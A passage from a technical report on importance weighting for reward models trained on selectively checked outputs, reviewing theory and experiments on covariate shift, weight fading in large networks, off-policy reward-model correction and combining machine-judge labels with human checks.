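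They measure error by the excess loss, which is the trained model's average loss on the target distribution minus the lowest loss the model family can achieve there. For $n$ labels and $d$ parameters, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\text{excess loss}\le c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)\log(d/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $S$ is the source distribution (the checked segments) and $T$ is the target distribution. $\mathcal I_S$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss on checked segments rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The more sharply the loss rises, the more precisely the parameters can be estimated from the labels, so the inverse $\mathcal I_S^{-1}$ describes the uncertainty left in the parameters. $\mathcal I_T$ describes how much that uncertainty raises the loss on the target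 distribution; an uncertain parameter adds little loss if few target segments depend on it. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

Consider a model with one parameter for the log-odds of an error in flagged segments and another for unflagged ones. A label with error probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the information about its own group's parameter, which is 0.21 for a flagged segment and 0.0196 for an unflagged one. In the 450/50 design, the two matrices are therefore

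$$\mathcal I_S=\begin{pmatrix}0.9\times0.21&0\\0&0.1\times0.0196\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\mathcal I_T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\times0.21&0\\0&0.9\times0.0196\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries of $\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1}$ are 1/9 and 9, equal to the normalised weights, and the trace is 9.1. With random checks, the trace would be 2, the number of parameters. Weighting would not change this model, because each group has its own parameter. Under the flagged-only design, the lower entry of $\mathcal I_S$ is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the bound doesn't apply.

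Weights matter more when the two groups share parameters, as they do in the logistic regression on risk scores. The next table assumes that the log-odds follow a straight line close to the four rates in the previous table. It gives the trace for each design, or its counterpart for a weighted fit, and the number of random checks that would give the same expected excess loss. These are large-sample figures, so they are approximate for 500 labels.

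| Design and fit, 500 checks | Trace | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks, no weights | 2.0 | 500 |
| 450/50, no weights | 2.8 | 364 |
| 450/50, full weights | 9.0 | 111 |
| Flagged-only, no weights | 3.4 | 293 |

Using full weights in the 450/50 design has much the same effect as discarding more than two-thirds of the labels. The weights nearly eliminate the influence of the 450 flagged labels, which contain good information about the slope of the line.

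The flagged-only result is more surprising. Ge and colleagues don't require finite importance weights, so their theory allows a region with no labels as long as the labelled region determines all the parameters. If a straight line is the correct model, two flagged scores are enough to find it, but flagged labels can't confirm that the model is correct.

For misspecified models with bounded weights, Ge and colleagues prove a similar bound for weighted maximum likelihood, with $\mathrm{Tr}(G_wH_w^{-1})$ in place of $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})$. $H_w$ measures how sharply the loss curves on the target distribution, and $G_w$ measures the noise in the weighted training signal, which grows with the squared weights. They also show that in some misspecified cases, unweighted training settles on the wrong parameters while weighted training finds the best ones. Their evidence that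 weighting is optimal is weaker, because the matching lower bound covers only specially constructed examples.

None of these theorems gives a usable guarantee for 500 labels. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the bound holds only once the number of labels exceeds a multiple of $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, even without any shift. With 100 parameters, $d^4$ is 100 million, though Ge and colleagues say the threshold may be higher than necessary. The theory also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. This assumption fails for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions.

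### Flexible models and the size of the largest weight

Kernel ridge regression is a more flexible method than a line with a few parameters. It searches a very large space of functions and penalises complicated ones, by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The norm $\|f\|$ is larger for less smooth functions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) asked when this method needs weights. They assumed that the true function belongs to the space, so the model is well-specified.

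If every importance weight is at most $B$ and the developer chooses the penalty well, the unweighted fit is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The best penalty shrinks as $B$ grows. In the 450/50 design, $B$ is 9. For one common type of kernel, the best penalty is then about half what it would be without a shift, and the error bound is the same as for 500/9 ≈ 56 labels from the target distribution. The bound covers the worst case, so a particular reward model might do much better.

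The penalty should be weaker because the unflagged region has few labels but most of the target segments. A penalty that seems right for the checked mix can smooth away details there, so a developer who chooses the penalty by testing on unweighted held-out checks may choose one that is too strong. Ma and colleagues also studied a fit with a fixed limit on $\|f\|$ instead of a penalty. Both approaches are optimal without a shift, but under a shift the limited fit can be much worse, even if the limit is loose enough to include the true function.

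When the importance weights are unbounded but their average square is finite, Ma and colleagues cap them at a level that rises with the number of labels, and the resulting fit is again close to optimal. For 500 labels and the 450/50 design's average squared weight of 8.1, their formula gives a cap of about 64, which would leave the weights of 9 unchanged. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extended both results to other losses, including the logistic loss, which suits verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect".

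The flagged-only design satisfies neither condition. The importance weight for an unflagged segment would be infinite, a problem that Feng and Tian call "not fixable in general". The flexible model also has nothing like the logistic line that could be used to extrapolate from flagged segments to unflagged ones.

Even a flexible model can be misspecified, for example if it can represent only smooth functions and the true error rate jumps at some point. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved that Shimodaira's distinction still applies in such cases. With more data, the unweighted fit approaches the best available function for the training mix, while the weighted fit approaches the best one for the target mix.

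*Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) reports that weights also helped in practice. On four activity-recognition datasets, with models trained on one person and tested on another, weights estimated from the data cut the squared error by 38% to 51%. This is a reason not to assume that a flexible model makes weights redundant, but it doesn't show that weighting helped because the model was misspecified. Two people may also perform the same activity differently, which would change the relation between input and label.

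### Which segments are worth checking

The best segments to check for an estimate may not be the best ones for training. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a model's average loss $L$ over $N$ segments by drawing segments at random, with probability $q_i$ for segment $i$. Each draw contributes $\ell_i/(Nq_i)$ to the estimate. If the probabilities are proportional to the losses, so that $q_i=\ell_i/\sum_j\ell_j$, then

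$$\frac{\ell_i}{Nq_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\ell_j=L.$$

Every draw gives the right answer, so the variance is zero. The developer can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the losses in advance, but predicted losses can come close. For an error rate, where the loss is 1 for a wrong segment and 0 for a correct one, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to the square root of the predicted chance of an error. In the running example, about 150 of 500 checks would go to flagged segments and 350 to unflagged ones.

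For training, the developer instead wants labels that narrow down the parameters. In the logistic regression on risk scores, a standard design criterion is to maximise the determinant of the Fisher information, which shrinks the overall uncertainty in the parameters. This criterion would put half the checks at a score of 0.3 and half at 0.9, with none at 0.1 or 0.7. The two scores are far apart, which helps determine the slope, and verdicts there are less predictable than at 0.1. If the logistic line is right, 500 such checks are about as informative as 594 random ones. But they cover only half of the output, so they can't support a weighted estimate of the error rate, and with only two scores they can't reveal a curve.

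Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied this criterion to reward models trained on pairs of responses. Let $\Phi_{i,1}$ and $\Phi_{i,2}$ be the features of the two responses just before the reward model's final layer, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that a person prefers the first one. The information from a set of comparisons is

$$\mathcal I=\sum_i(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^\top p_i(1-p_i).$$

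A comparison adds a lot to the determinant if its responses have very different features but similar scores. Repeating similar comparisons adds less than covering new directions. Risk ranking does not account for similarity between claims, so it would fill the budget with near-identical claims if they all had high risk scores.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two datasets, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They retrained the reward model after each batch of comparisons. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the determinant criterion, or by a version that also counts the information in earlier batches, ranked test responses more accurately than those trained with the other methods, and their results were more stable. Choosing only the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes was less reliable.

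The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, which probably made them more consistent than human verdicts. The tests measured ranking and the quality of the best of 500 responses, not whether scores matched real error rates. So the study supports choosing varied and informative comparisons, but it doesn't test whether a model trained on them needs weights.

### When a later model reuses the labels

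Developers may keep human verdicts for years and train several generations of reward models on them. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, studied what happens when one model selects the examples and another trains on them. They used the importance-weighted method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, so the weights were exactly right. The second model still sometimes learned less from the selected sample than from a random one.

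In one of their examples, points lie along a line in four clusters whose labels alternate between positive and negative. The two middle clusters are large, and each outer cluster holds 1% of the points. A linear model can't classify all four correctly, so when it is used to select points for labeling, most come from near the boundary between the large clusters and few come from the small ones. A more flexible model could classify the small clusters too, but the selected sample contains too few examples of them. The flexible model did worse with that sample than with a random one, especially when there were few labels.

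The weights correct how much each region counts, but they don't add information about a region with few checks. Suppose 5% of the unflagged segments in the running example are claims about drug doses. About 22 of 500 random checks would be of these claims. The 450/50 design would check two or three on average, with an 8% chance of checking none. The weighted total for dose claims is correct on average over many repetitions, but any one dataset gives a reward model very few of them to learn from.

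A large weight on a point with a misleading label can also make a later model less accurate. Van Tulder and Loog built a dataset with two dense clusters surrounded by a thin ring of points with misleading labels. The selecting model occasionally picked a ring point and gave it a large weight, which distorted a second model that fits curved boundaries. With 500 points available for selection, the second model's error rate was 4.2%, compared with 2.8% when it trained on a random sample. With 10,000 available, the rates were 2.1% and 1.6%. They had to tune the density of the ring to produce this effect, so it may be rare.

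On four existing datasets, some models did at least as well with the selected sample as with a random one, and others did worse. Dropping the weights helped in quite a few cases and hurt in others. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no selection can suit every later model, because a selective sample always has less detail somewhere. A developer who expects to reuse verdicts therefore has a reason to spread some checks widely, even if the current reward model would gain more from a narrower selection.

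### Is a reward model well-specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that adding parameters brings a model closer to the truth and makes it less sensitive to a changed mix. This is plausible for a reward model built on a large language model and trained with cross-entropy. Such a model isn't restricted to linear relationships and can easily learn that exact figures raise the risk in one context but not in another. If it is close enough to well-specified, the weights mostly add noise.

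But a large network can still be misspecified because of how developers use it. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on fixed features from a language model, so their reward model could only use distinctions that those features preserved. Short training and strong penalties also restrict what a large model can learn. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so a network of any size that uses it can't represent the preferences of people who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores that best fit such preferences depend on how often each pair appears in the training data.

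Even a flexible model can also learn the wrong error rates when selection isn't ignorable. In the earlier case, the risk score uses a source search that the reward model can't see. A model that fits each kind of claim perfectly, trained on the 450/50 labels without weights, would learn an error rate of 48% for plain claims and 20% for claims with exact figures. The true rates are 3% and 12%, so this model needs weights from the recorded selection probabilities even though it can represent the true rates.

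Few labels are a separate problem, because even a well-specified model can't learn much about unflagged segments from 50 labels. (Networks that fit their training data perfectly raise a further question, about whether weights affect them at all.)

A developer can test for some of these problems by training the reward model with and without weights and comparing the predictions. If the model is well-specified and selection is ignorable, both versions should approach the same function as labels accumulate. A gap too large to be sampling error is evidence that at least one assumption fails. In the straight-line example, the two fits differ by about 8 percentage points at a risk score of 0.1, while the two logistic fits nearly agree. A small gap is weaker evidence that both assumptions hold, because with only 50 unflagged labels the weighted version is so noisy that the test can detect only large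 differences.

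## Whether weights change what a large neural network learns

When a model is too simple to fit its training data, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, importance weights determine where its errors fall. But a large neural network can often fit every label in its training data, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift. Networks trained long enough to reach this point end up nearly the same with or without weights. Whether a reward model reaches it depends on how long the developer trains it and how easily it can memorise noisy verdicts.

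### How the weights fade

Suppose a reward model has a single input feature $x$ and gives each segment log-odds of $\theta x+b$ of being correct. It trains on two labeled segments, an unflagged one at $x=1$ that the checker marked correct, with a weight of 9, and a flagged one at $x=-1$ that the checker marked wrong, with a weight of 1/9. Any model with $\theta>|b|$ classifies both segments correctly. Raising $\theta$ further makes the model more confident and always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a minimum and $\theta$ keeps growing.

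Let $m$ be the margin, the log-odds that the model gives to the true label. When $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a label with weight $w$ contributes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight $w$ therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log w$. For the two labels, these reductions differ by $\log 81$, or about 4.4. This difference is large compared with the margins early in training, but it matters less as they grow.

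The table shows the boundary, the value of $x$ at which the model gives even odds. Its values hold when $\theta$ and $b$ start at zero, the loss is exactly $w\,e^{-m}$ and the training steps are very small. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Boundary with weights | Boundary without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 | 0 |
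| 1,000,000 | −0.15 | 0 |

The weights first push the boundary close to the flagged segment. The boundary then drifts back towards the midpoint, but slowly, because the margins grow only with the logarithm of training time. Even after very long training, the weights add about 2.2 to the log-odds of every segment, but the scores are by then so large that this changes the model's decision on few segments.

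### Experiments with cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this fading in practical networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), that share was no longer clearly related to the weights.

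The networks also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure is based on majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Still, the choice of weights seems to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

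Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. In a ten-class image task, weights that matched the class proportions in the test set raised accuracy early in training, but the benefit wore off, in some cases over as many as 200 epochs.

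Adding label noise alone still left the weights making little difference. With 5% of the cat and dog labels reversed, the network memorised the reversed labels too.

Another of their experiments is closer to human checks of selected segments. They removed some of the images of one class and tried to make up for the imbalance with weights, but the trained networks still favoured the larger class. They suggest discarding examples from the larger class instead, if the dataset is large enough. In the 450/50 design, this would mean keeping all 50 unflagged labels and only five or six of the 450 flagged ones. The remaining set of about 56 labels would have the right mix, but it is slightly smaller than the effective sample size of 62.

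An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the margin explanation, because an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. It also means that the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, and a penalty that a developer chose for other reasons is unlikely to give them the right amount of influence. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs, though Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

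### Proofs for linear models and wide networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast the weights fade in a linear classifier that can get every training label right. Let $\theta_t$ be its parameters after $t$ steps. Let $\theta^*$ be the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples, and let $\gamma^*$ be the width of that gap. With $n$ examples and weights $w$ scaled to sum to 1, they prove that, up to a constant factor,

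$$\left\|\frac{\theta_t}{\|\theta_t\|}-\theta^*\right\|\lesssim\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

Here $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $p^*$ is a set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the developer's weights are from $p^*$. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly the classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not which boundary it converges to.

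The bound suggests that training is fastest when the heaviest weights fall on the examples hardest to classify. Importance weights in the 450/50 design instead favour unflagged segments, most of which are easy. Byrd and Lipton likewise saw slower convergence with more extreme weights.

If no boundary can get every label right, the weights keep part of their influence. Xu and colleagues split such data into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part it can't. The weights permanently affect the parameters that depend on the second part.

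For neural networks, they prove that a very weak penalty on the parameters leads to the same maximum margin for any bounded importance weights. The proof requires a network that fits all its labels and has no bias terms, and their experiments used only five hidden units. They also bound the error rate on the target distribution. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the average squared importance weight, which is 2.8 for the 450/50 design. This factor comes from the difference between the checked mix and the target mix, so it applies even to a network trained without importance weights.

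Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to squared loss and to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, where each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting that training can reach this way fits every label, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the difference between the predictions from weighted and unweighted training shrinks to zero as width grows.

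They also show why a small L2 penalty doesn't preserve the effect of the weights. With squared loss, if the penalised network still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$. In a demonstration with five handwritten 0s and one handwritten 1, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different parameters, but neither could fit the labels. A developer who relies on a penalty to preserve the weights' effect therefore has to accept a worse fit to the training data.

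A different loss function could avoid this trade-off. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With a loss of $m^{-a}$, a weighted label contributes

$$w\,m^{-a}=\left(\frac{m}{w^{1/a}}\right)^{-a}.$$

The weight divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant amount from it, so its effect doesn't disappear as the margins grow. The cited result covers only linear classifiers.

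### Noisy verdicts and short training

These proofs assume that training goes on indefinitely, but developers often train reward models for only about one epoch. For example, in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) stop reward model training early, based on performance on 100 held-out examples. In a single epoch, the network has no chance to memorise a label before training on it. So if the recorded selection probabilities are right, each weighted update is on average a step towards lower loss over all segments. The weights should therefore matter in a short training run.

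When labels are scarce, the model produced by a short run may depend on when a single example appears. With batches of eight, one epoch of the 450/50 data takes 63 updates. Checkers find one unflagged error on average, which appears in only one of those updates, and that update carries a very large weight.

Noise in the labels can also preserve the weights' effect, but only if the network can't memorise it. For example, a reward model that can detect only whether a claim contains an exact figure can't tell which claims without exact figures are wrong, so it can't fit every label. The weights then determine the error rate it learns, however long it trains. But real claims nearly always differ in wording, so a large network can memorise the verdict on each one, as the networks in Byrd and Lipton's experiment memorised reversed labels.

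A developer can check whether the weights still affect the model's decisions by comparing the loss on training labels with the loss on held-out labels. In the 450/50 design, a model that gives each group its true error rate has an average unweighted loss of 0.56. A lower training loss means that the model has either found real differences within the groups or started to memorise. If the held-out loss falls as well, the differences are real. If only the training loss approaches zero, the weights have probably lost much of their effect. By then the model gives most training segments a probability near 0 or 1, so its scores would be useless as error rates even without selection.

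### Selection bias that offsets overfitting

Weights that still affect a network can also make it worse. Farquhar and colleagues used the LURE weights, which they derived for segments drawn one at a time, to train two kinds of model on actively selected data. The weights improved a linear regression on a curved relation, as theory predicts for a misspecified model, but made a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters slightly worse at classifying images of handwritten digits. The effect on the network was similar or neutral when they changed the images, the type of network or the class balance.

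This was surprising because, for a fixed model, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss as intended. On the handwritten digits, they also reduced its variance.

Farquhar and colleagues explain the result by a second bias, which comes from overfitting. Active selection favours hard examples, so the unweighted training loss overstates the loss on typical ones. In the running example, a model that predicts the true rates has a loss of 0.56 on the checked mix but 0.15 on the full output. Overfitting instead makes the training loss understate the loss on new data. If the two biases are about equally large, they partly cancel, and removing only the first leaves the second uncorrected.

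Their measurements fit this account. In the linear regression, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so correcting the selection helped. For the digit classifier, the two were similar in size and opposite in direction. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so correcting the selection could not help much.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training depends on which parameters have the lowest loss, and two errors in the size of the loss can cancel without improving those parameters. Farquhar and colleagues compare the selection bias to an improvised form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They don't show that the bias would work as well as a penalty designed for that purpose.

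They give some rules of thumb for when to use the weights, and these point in different directions for the 450/50 design:

| The weights help more when | 450/50 design |
|---|---|
| The data are strongly imbalanced, so selection over-represents rare cases | Favours weights: flagged segments are 10% of the output and 90% of the labels |
| The model overfits little | Against weights, if a large network trains for long on 500 labels |
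| Selection probabilities are close to proportional to the losses | Against weights: a flagged segment is 81 times as likely to be checked, but its expected loss is only about 6 times as high |
| The pool of examples represents the cases where the model will be used | Favours weights, until the policy changes |

Their experiments give little support to the rule about imbalance. The main digit dataset was already imbalanced and had noisy labels, yet correcting for the selection still made the network slightly worse. The networks were also tiny compared with reward models, and none of the experiments used text. Their advice on evaluation is better supported. When a developer only measures a finished model's loss on fresh labels, overfitting can't offset the bias from selection, so they expect the weights usually to help.

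### Reweighting a reward model towards the current policy

The best-known recent use of importance weights in reward modelling corrects for a different shift. A reward model trains on responses from an early version of the policy. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones people judged, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), periodically pauses the policy's training and retrains the reward model on the original labels, with more weight on responses that the current policy would be likely to write.

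For a prompt $s$ with preferred response $a^w$ and rejected response $a^l$, the full weight is

$$w=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(a^w\mid s)\,P_{\text{new}}(a^l\mid s)}{P_{\text{old}}(a^w\mid s)\,P_{\text{old}}(a^l\mid s)},$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original model and the current policy give to each response. The developer can compute both without new labels or samples.

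Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The win rate was how often this model rated the trained policy's summary above a reference summary. OCRM raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs, for a policy with 1 billion parameters, and from 80.5% to 89.6% for one with 1.5 billion. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

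But OCRM changes more than the reward model. Where standard training penalises drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, OCRM penalises drift from the policy at the start of the current stage, which lets the policy move further overall. It also resets the optimiser and the value network, a helper network that predicts the reward. A single run of each version shows how much these changes matter:

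| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With resets | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or simply from retraining the reward model, since no version retrains it without weights. That difference is also not much larger than the chance variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for standard training in the main experiment.

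The weights were almost equal. The full ratio multiplies probabilities over every word of both responses, so it can be extremely large. If its logarithm is 200, the weight is nearly $10^{87}$. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces this one to $e^{0.2}=1.22$. In their main experiments, they first applied mixing, which limits the ratio to 10, so the largest possible weight was $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A log-ratio of −200 still gives a weight of 0.82. So a pair that the current policy would be vastly less likely to write than the original model counts for only about a fifth less than the most heavily weighted pair.

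They justify the exponent by saying that it roughly gives the geometric mean of the probability ratios for individual tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes. Their chatbot responses had 106 tokens each, so a geometric mean over both responses would need an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005, which is nearly five times the one they used.

Varying the exponent also suggests that the weights contributed little. Without the mixing, win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard training. An exponent of 0.03 turns the same log-ratio of 200 into a weight of about 400, yet win rates show no trend as the exponent increases. These experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but they only weakly support importance weighting as the reason.

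Full weights did help in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The reward model had only four hidden units, and retraining it with full weights led to a nearly optimal policy in three stages, while standard training stalled. A network this small can't represent the true reward everywhere, so the model is misspecified, and in theory weights should help.

OCRM's weights correct only for changes in the policy since the training pairs were sampled, not for which outputs people checked. Its training data include a preference for every sampled pair. A developer who reuses verdicts on risky segments would have to correct for both by multiplying the policy's probability ratio by the inverse of the selection probability. The combined weights would usually vary even more.

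### Choosing weights by their effect on the trained model

Two papers from 2026 choose each label's weight by estimating how increasing that weight would change the trained reward model, rather than deriving it from how the label entered the data.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) wanted a reward model to rely less on length and formatting. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 74,508 preference pairs and evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses. The better response is longer or more heavily formatted in the benchmark's easy comparisons and plainer in its hard ones. The model chose correctly on 87.6% of easy comparisons but only 42.4% of hard ones.

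To find useful weights, they generated many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that fit a training pair better also do better on the hard questions, then giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on those questions. They call this estimated effect a *susceptibility*. For a benchmark loss $\phi$, a pair's loss $\ell_j$ and the average training loss $L$, it is

$$\chi_j=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big),$$

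where the covariance is taken over the altered copies. A negative value means that more weight on pair $j$ should reduce the benchmark loss. They then solved for the smallest change in the weights that should raise the loss on easy questions and lower it on normal and hard ones, and retrained the model.

Accuracy on hard questions rose by 14.2 points, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on easy questions fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. A simple weighting by length did much worse. Estimating the susceptibilities took a lot of compute, about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. The weights also worked on other models in the same family, raising accuracy on hard questions by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one. For a model from a different family, the gain was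 only 2.8 points.

So new weights can greatly change a large reward model under ordinary training, though it is less clear that the weights alone caused the change. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs that the calculation gave a negative weight. Swapping a label changes what the network has to fit, so its effect wouldn't fade the way the effect of a weight can.

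The new weights also caused damage that did not show up in average accuracy. On easy comparisons about sensitive requests that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on hard questions. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost eliminated the drop but gained only 10.2 points on hard questions and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

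The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, which favours the method. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent test either, because they consulted it when choosing their settings.

Driss and colleagues choose weights that minimise the trained model's loss on a small, carefully labelled target dataset. If $A(w)$ is the model that results from training with weights $w$, and $L'$ is the loss on the target data, they look for

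$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;L'\big(A(w)\big).$$

They differentiate through the training process to compute how $L'$ would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjust the weights and continue training. To save computation, they can do this over a stretch of the training run, such as a tenth of it. Looking only about one step ahead worked much worse, which may explain some earlier failures of this approach. They can also learn a formula that sets a pair's weight from its content, so new data don't need a new search.

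One experiment trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences from the website Arena, using 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target data. On another 6,796 such comparisons, the model trained with weighted examples had a loss of 0.578. The best method that selected examples instead of weighting them reached 0.619. The unweighted model's loss was about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every pair even odds. The weights are never negative, so the improvement didn't require swapping any labels.

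Xu and colleagues argued that if a developer learns the weights and the model together on the same training loss, the weights eventually all become equal once the model fits every label. Driss and colleagues instead judge the weights by performance on target data outside the training set, so fitting every training label doesn't make all weights equally good.

For human checks of risky segments, the target data would have to be verdicts on a representative sample of the output, which the flagged-only design lacks. In the 450/50 design, the 50 unflagged verdicts contain one error on average, and a search over weights could easily fit that error instead of the general pattern. A developer with thousands of representative verdicts could use this approach, but could also simply add them to the training data.

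Weights chosen for their effect on a model also can't replace selection probabilities in an estimate. They may be close to zero for a common kind of segment because the model already handles it well, and an error rate computed with them would then mostly leave out those segments.

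## Filling the unchecked segments with machine labels

Fifty human checks of unflagged segments are too few to teach a reward model much about unflagged text, however they are weighted. A machine judge can cheaply label all 10,000 segments, but it makes mistakes, which may fall mostly on one kind of segment. A developer can train on the judge's labels for every segment and use the human checks to estimate and remove the judge's error.

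### The combined loss

Let $\hat y_i$ be the judge's label for segment $i$ and $y_i$ the human one, and write $\ell_i(\theta;y)$ for the loss on that segment when its label is $y$. As before, $S_i$ is 1 if somebody checks the segment, and $\pi_i$ is its selection probability. The combined loss is

$$L_c(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\theta;\hat y_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\Big[\ell_i(\theta;y_i)-\ell_i(\theta;\hat y_i)\Big].$$

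The left-hand sum would be the average loss if the machine labels were all correct. The right-hand sum corrects for their errors by adding up, over the checked segments, the loss under the human label minus the loss under the machine label, divided by the segment's selection probability.

Over repeated draws of the sample, $S_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, so the machine-label terms cancel, leaving the average loss under human labels on all $N$ segments. The estimate is therefore right on average however inaccurate the judge is, even if it guesses at random. But every selection probability must be known and above zero, and the judge's labels must not depend on which segments people checked. If the developer trained the judge on those checks, it would agree with people more often on the checked segments than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

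The judge's accuracy matters for the variance. If software decides separately for each segment whether to check it, then for a fixed model

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(L_c(\theta)\big)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\Big[\ell_i(\theta;y_i)-\ell_i(\theta;\hat y_i)\Big]^2.$$

When the judge and the human agree on a segment, the bracketed term is zero, so the segment adds no noise, however large its weight. Without a judge, the bracket in the importance-weighted loss contains the full loss $\ell_i(\theta;y_i)$ instead.

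### Correcting a judge that misses errors

Suppose the judge in the running example never marks a correct segment as wrong. It catches 80% of the errors in flagged segments (240 of 300) but only 25% of the errors in unflagged segments (45 of 180), because the unflagged errors look like ordinary text. It therefore reports 285 errors, an error rate of 2.85%, when the true rate is 4.8%.

Under the 450/50 design, people find an average of 27 errors that the judge missed among the flagged checks and 0.75 among the unflagged ones. With weights of 2.22 and 180, these count as 60 and 135 errors. The correction raises the estimate by 1.95 points to 4.8%.

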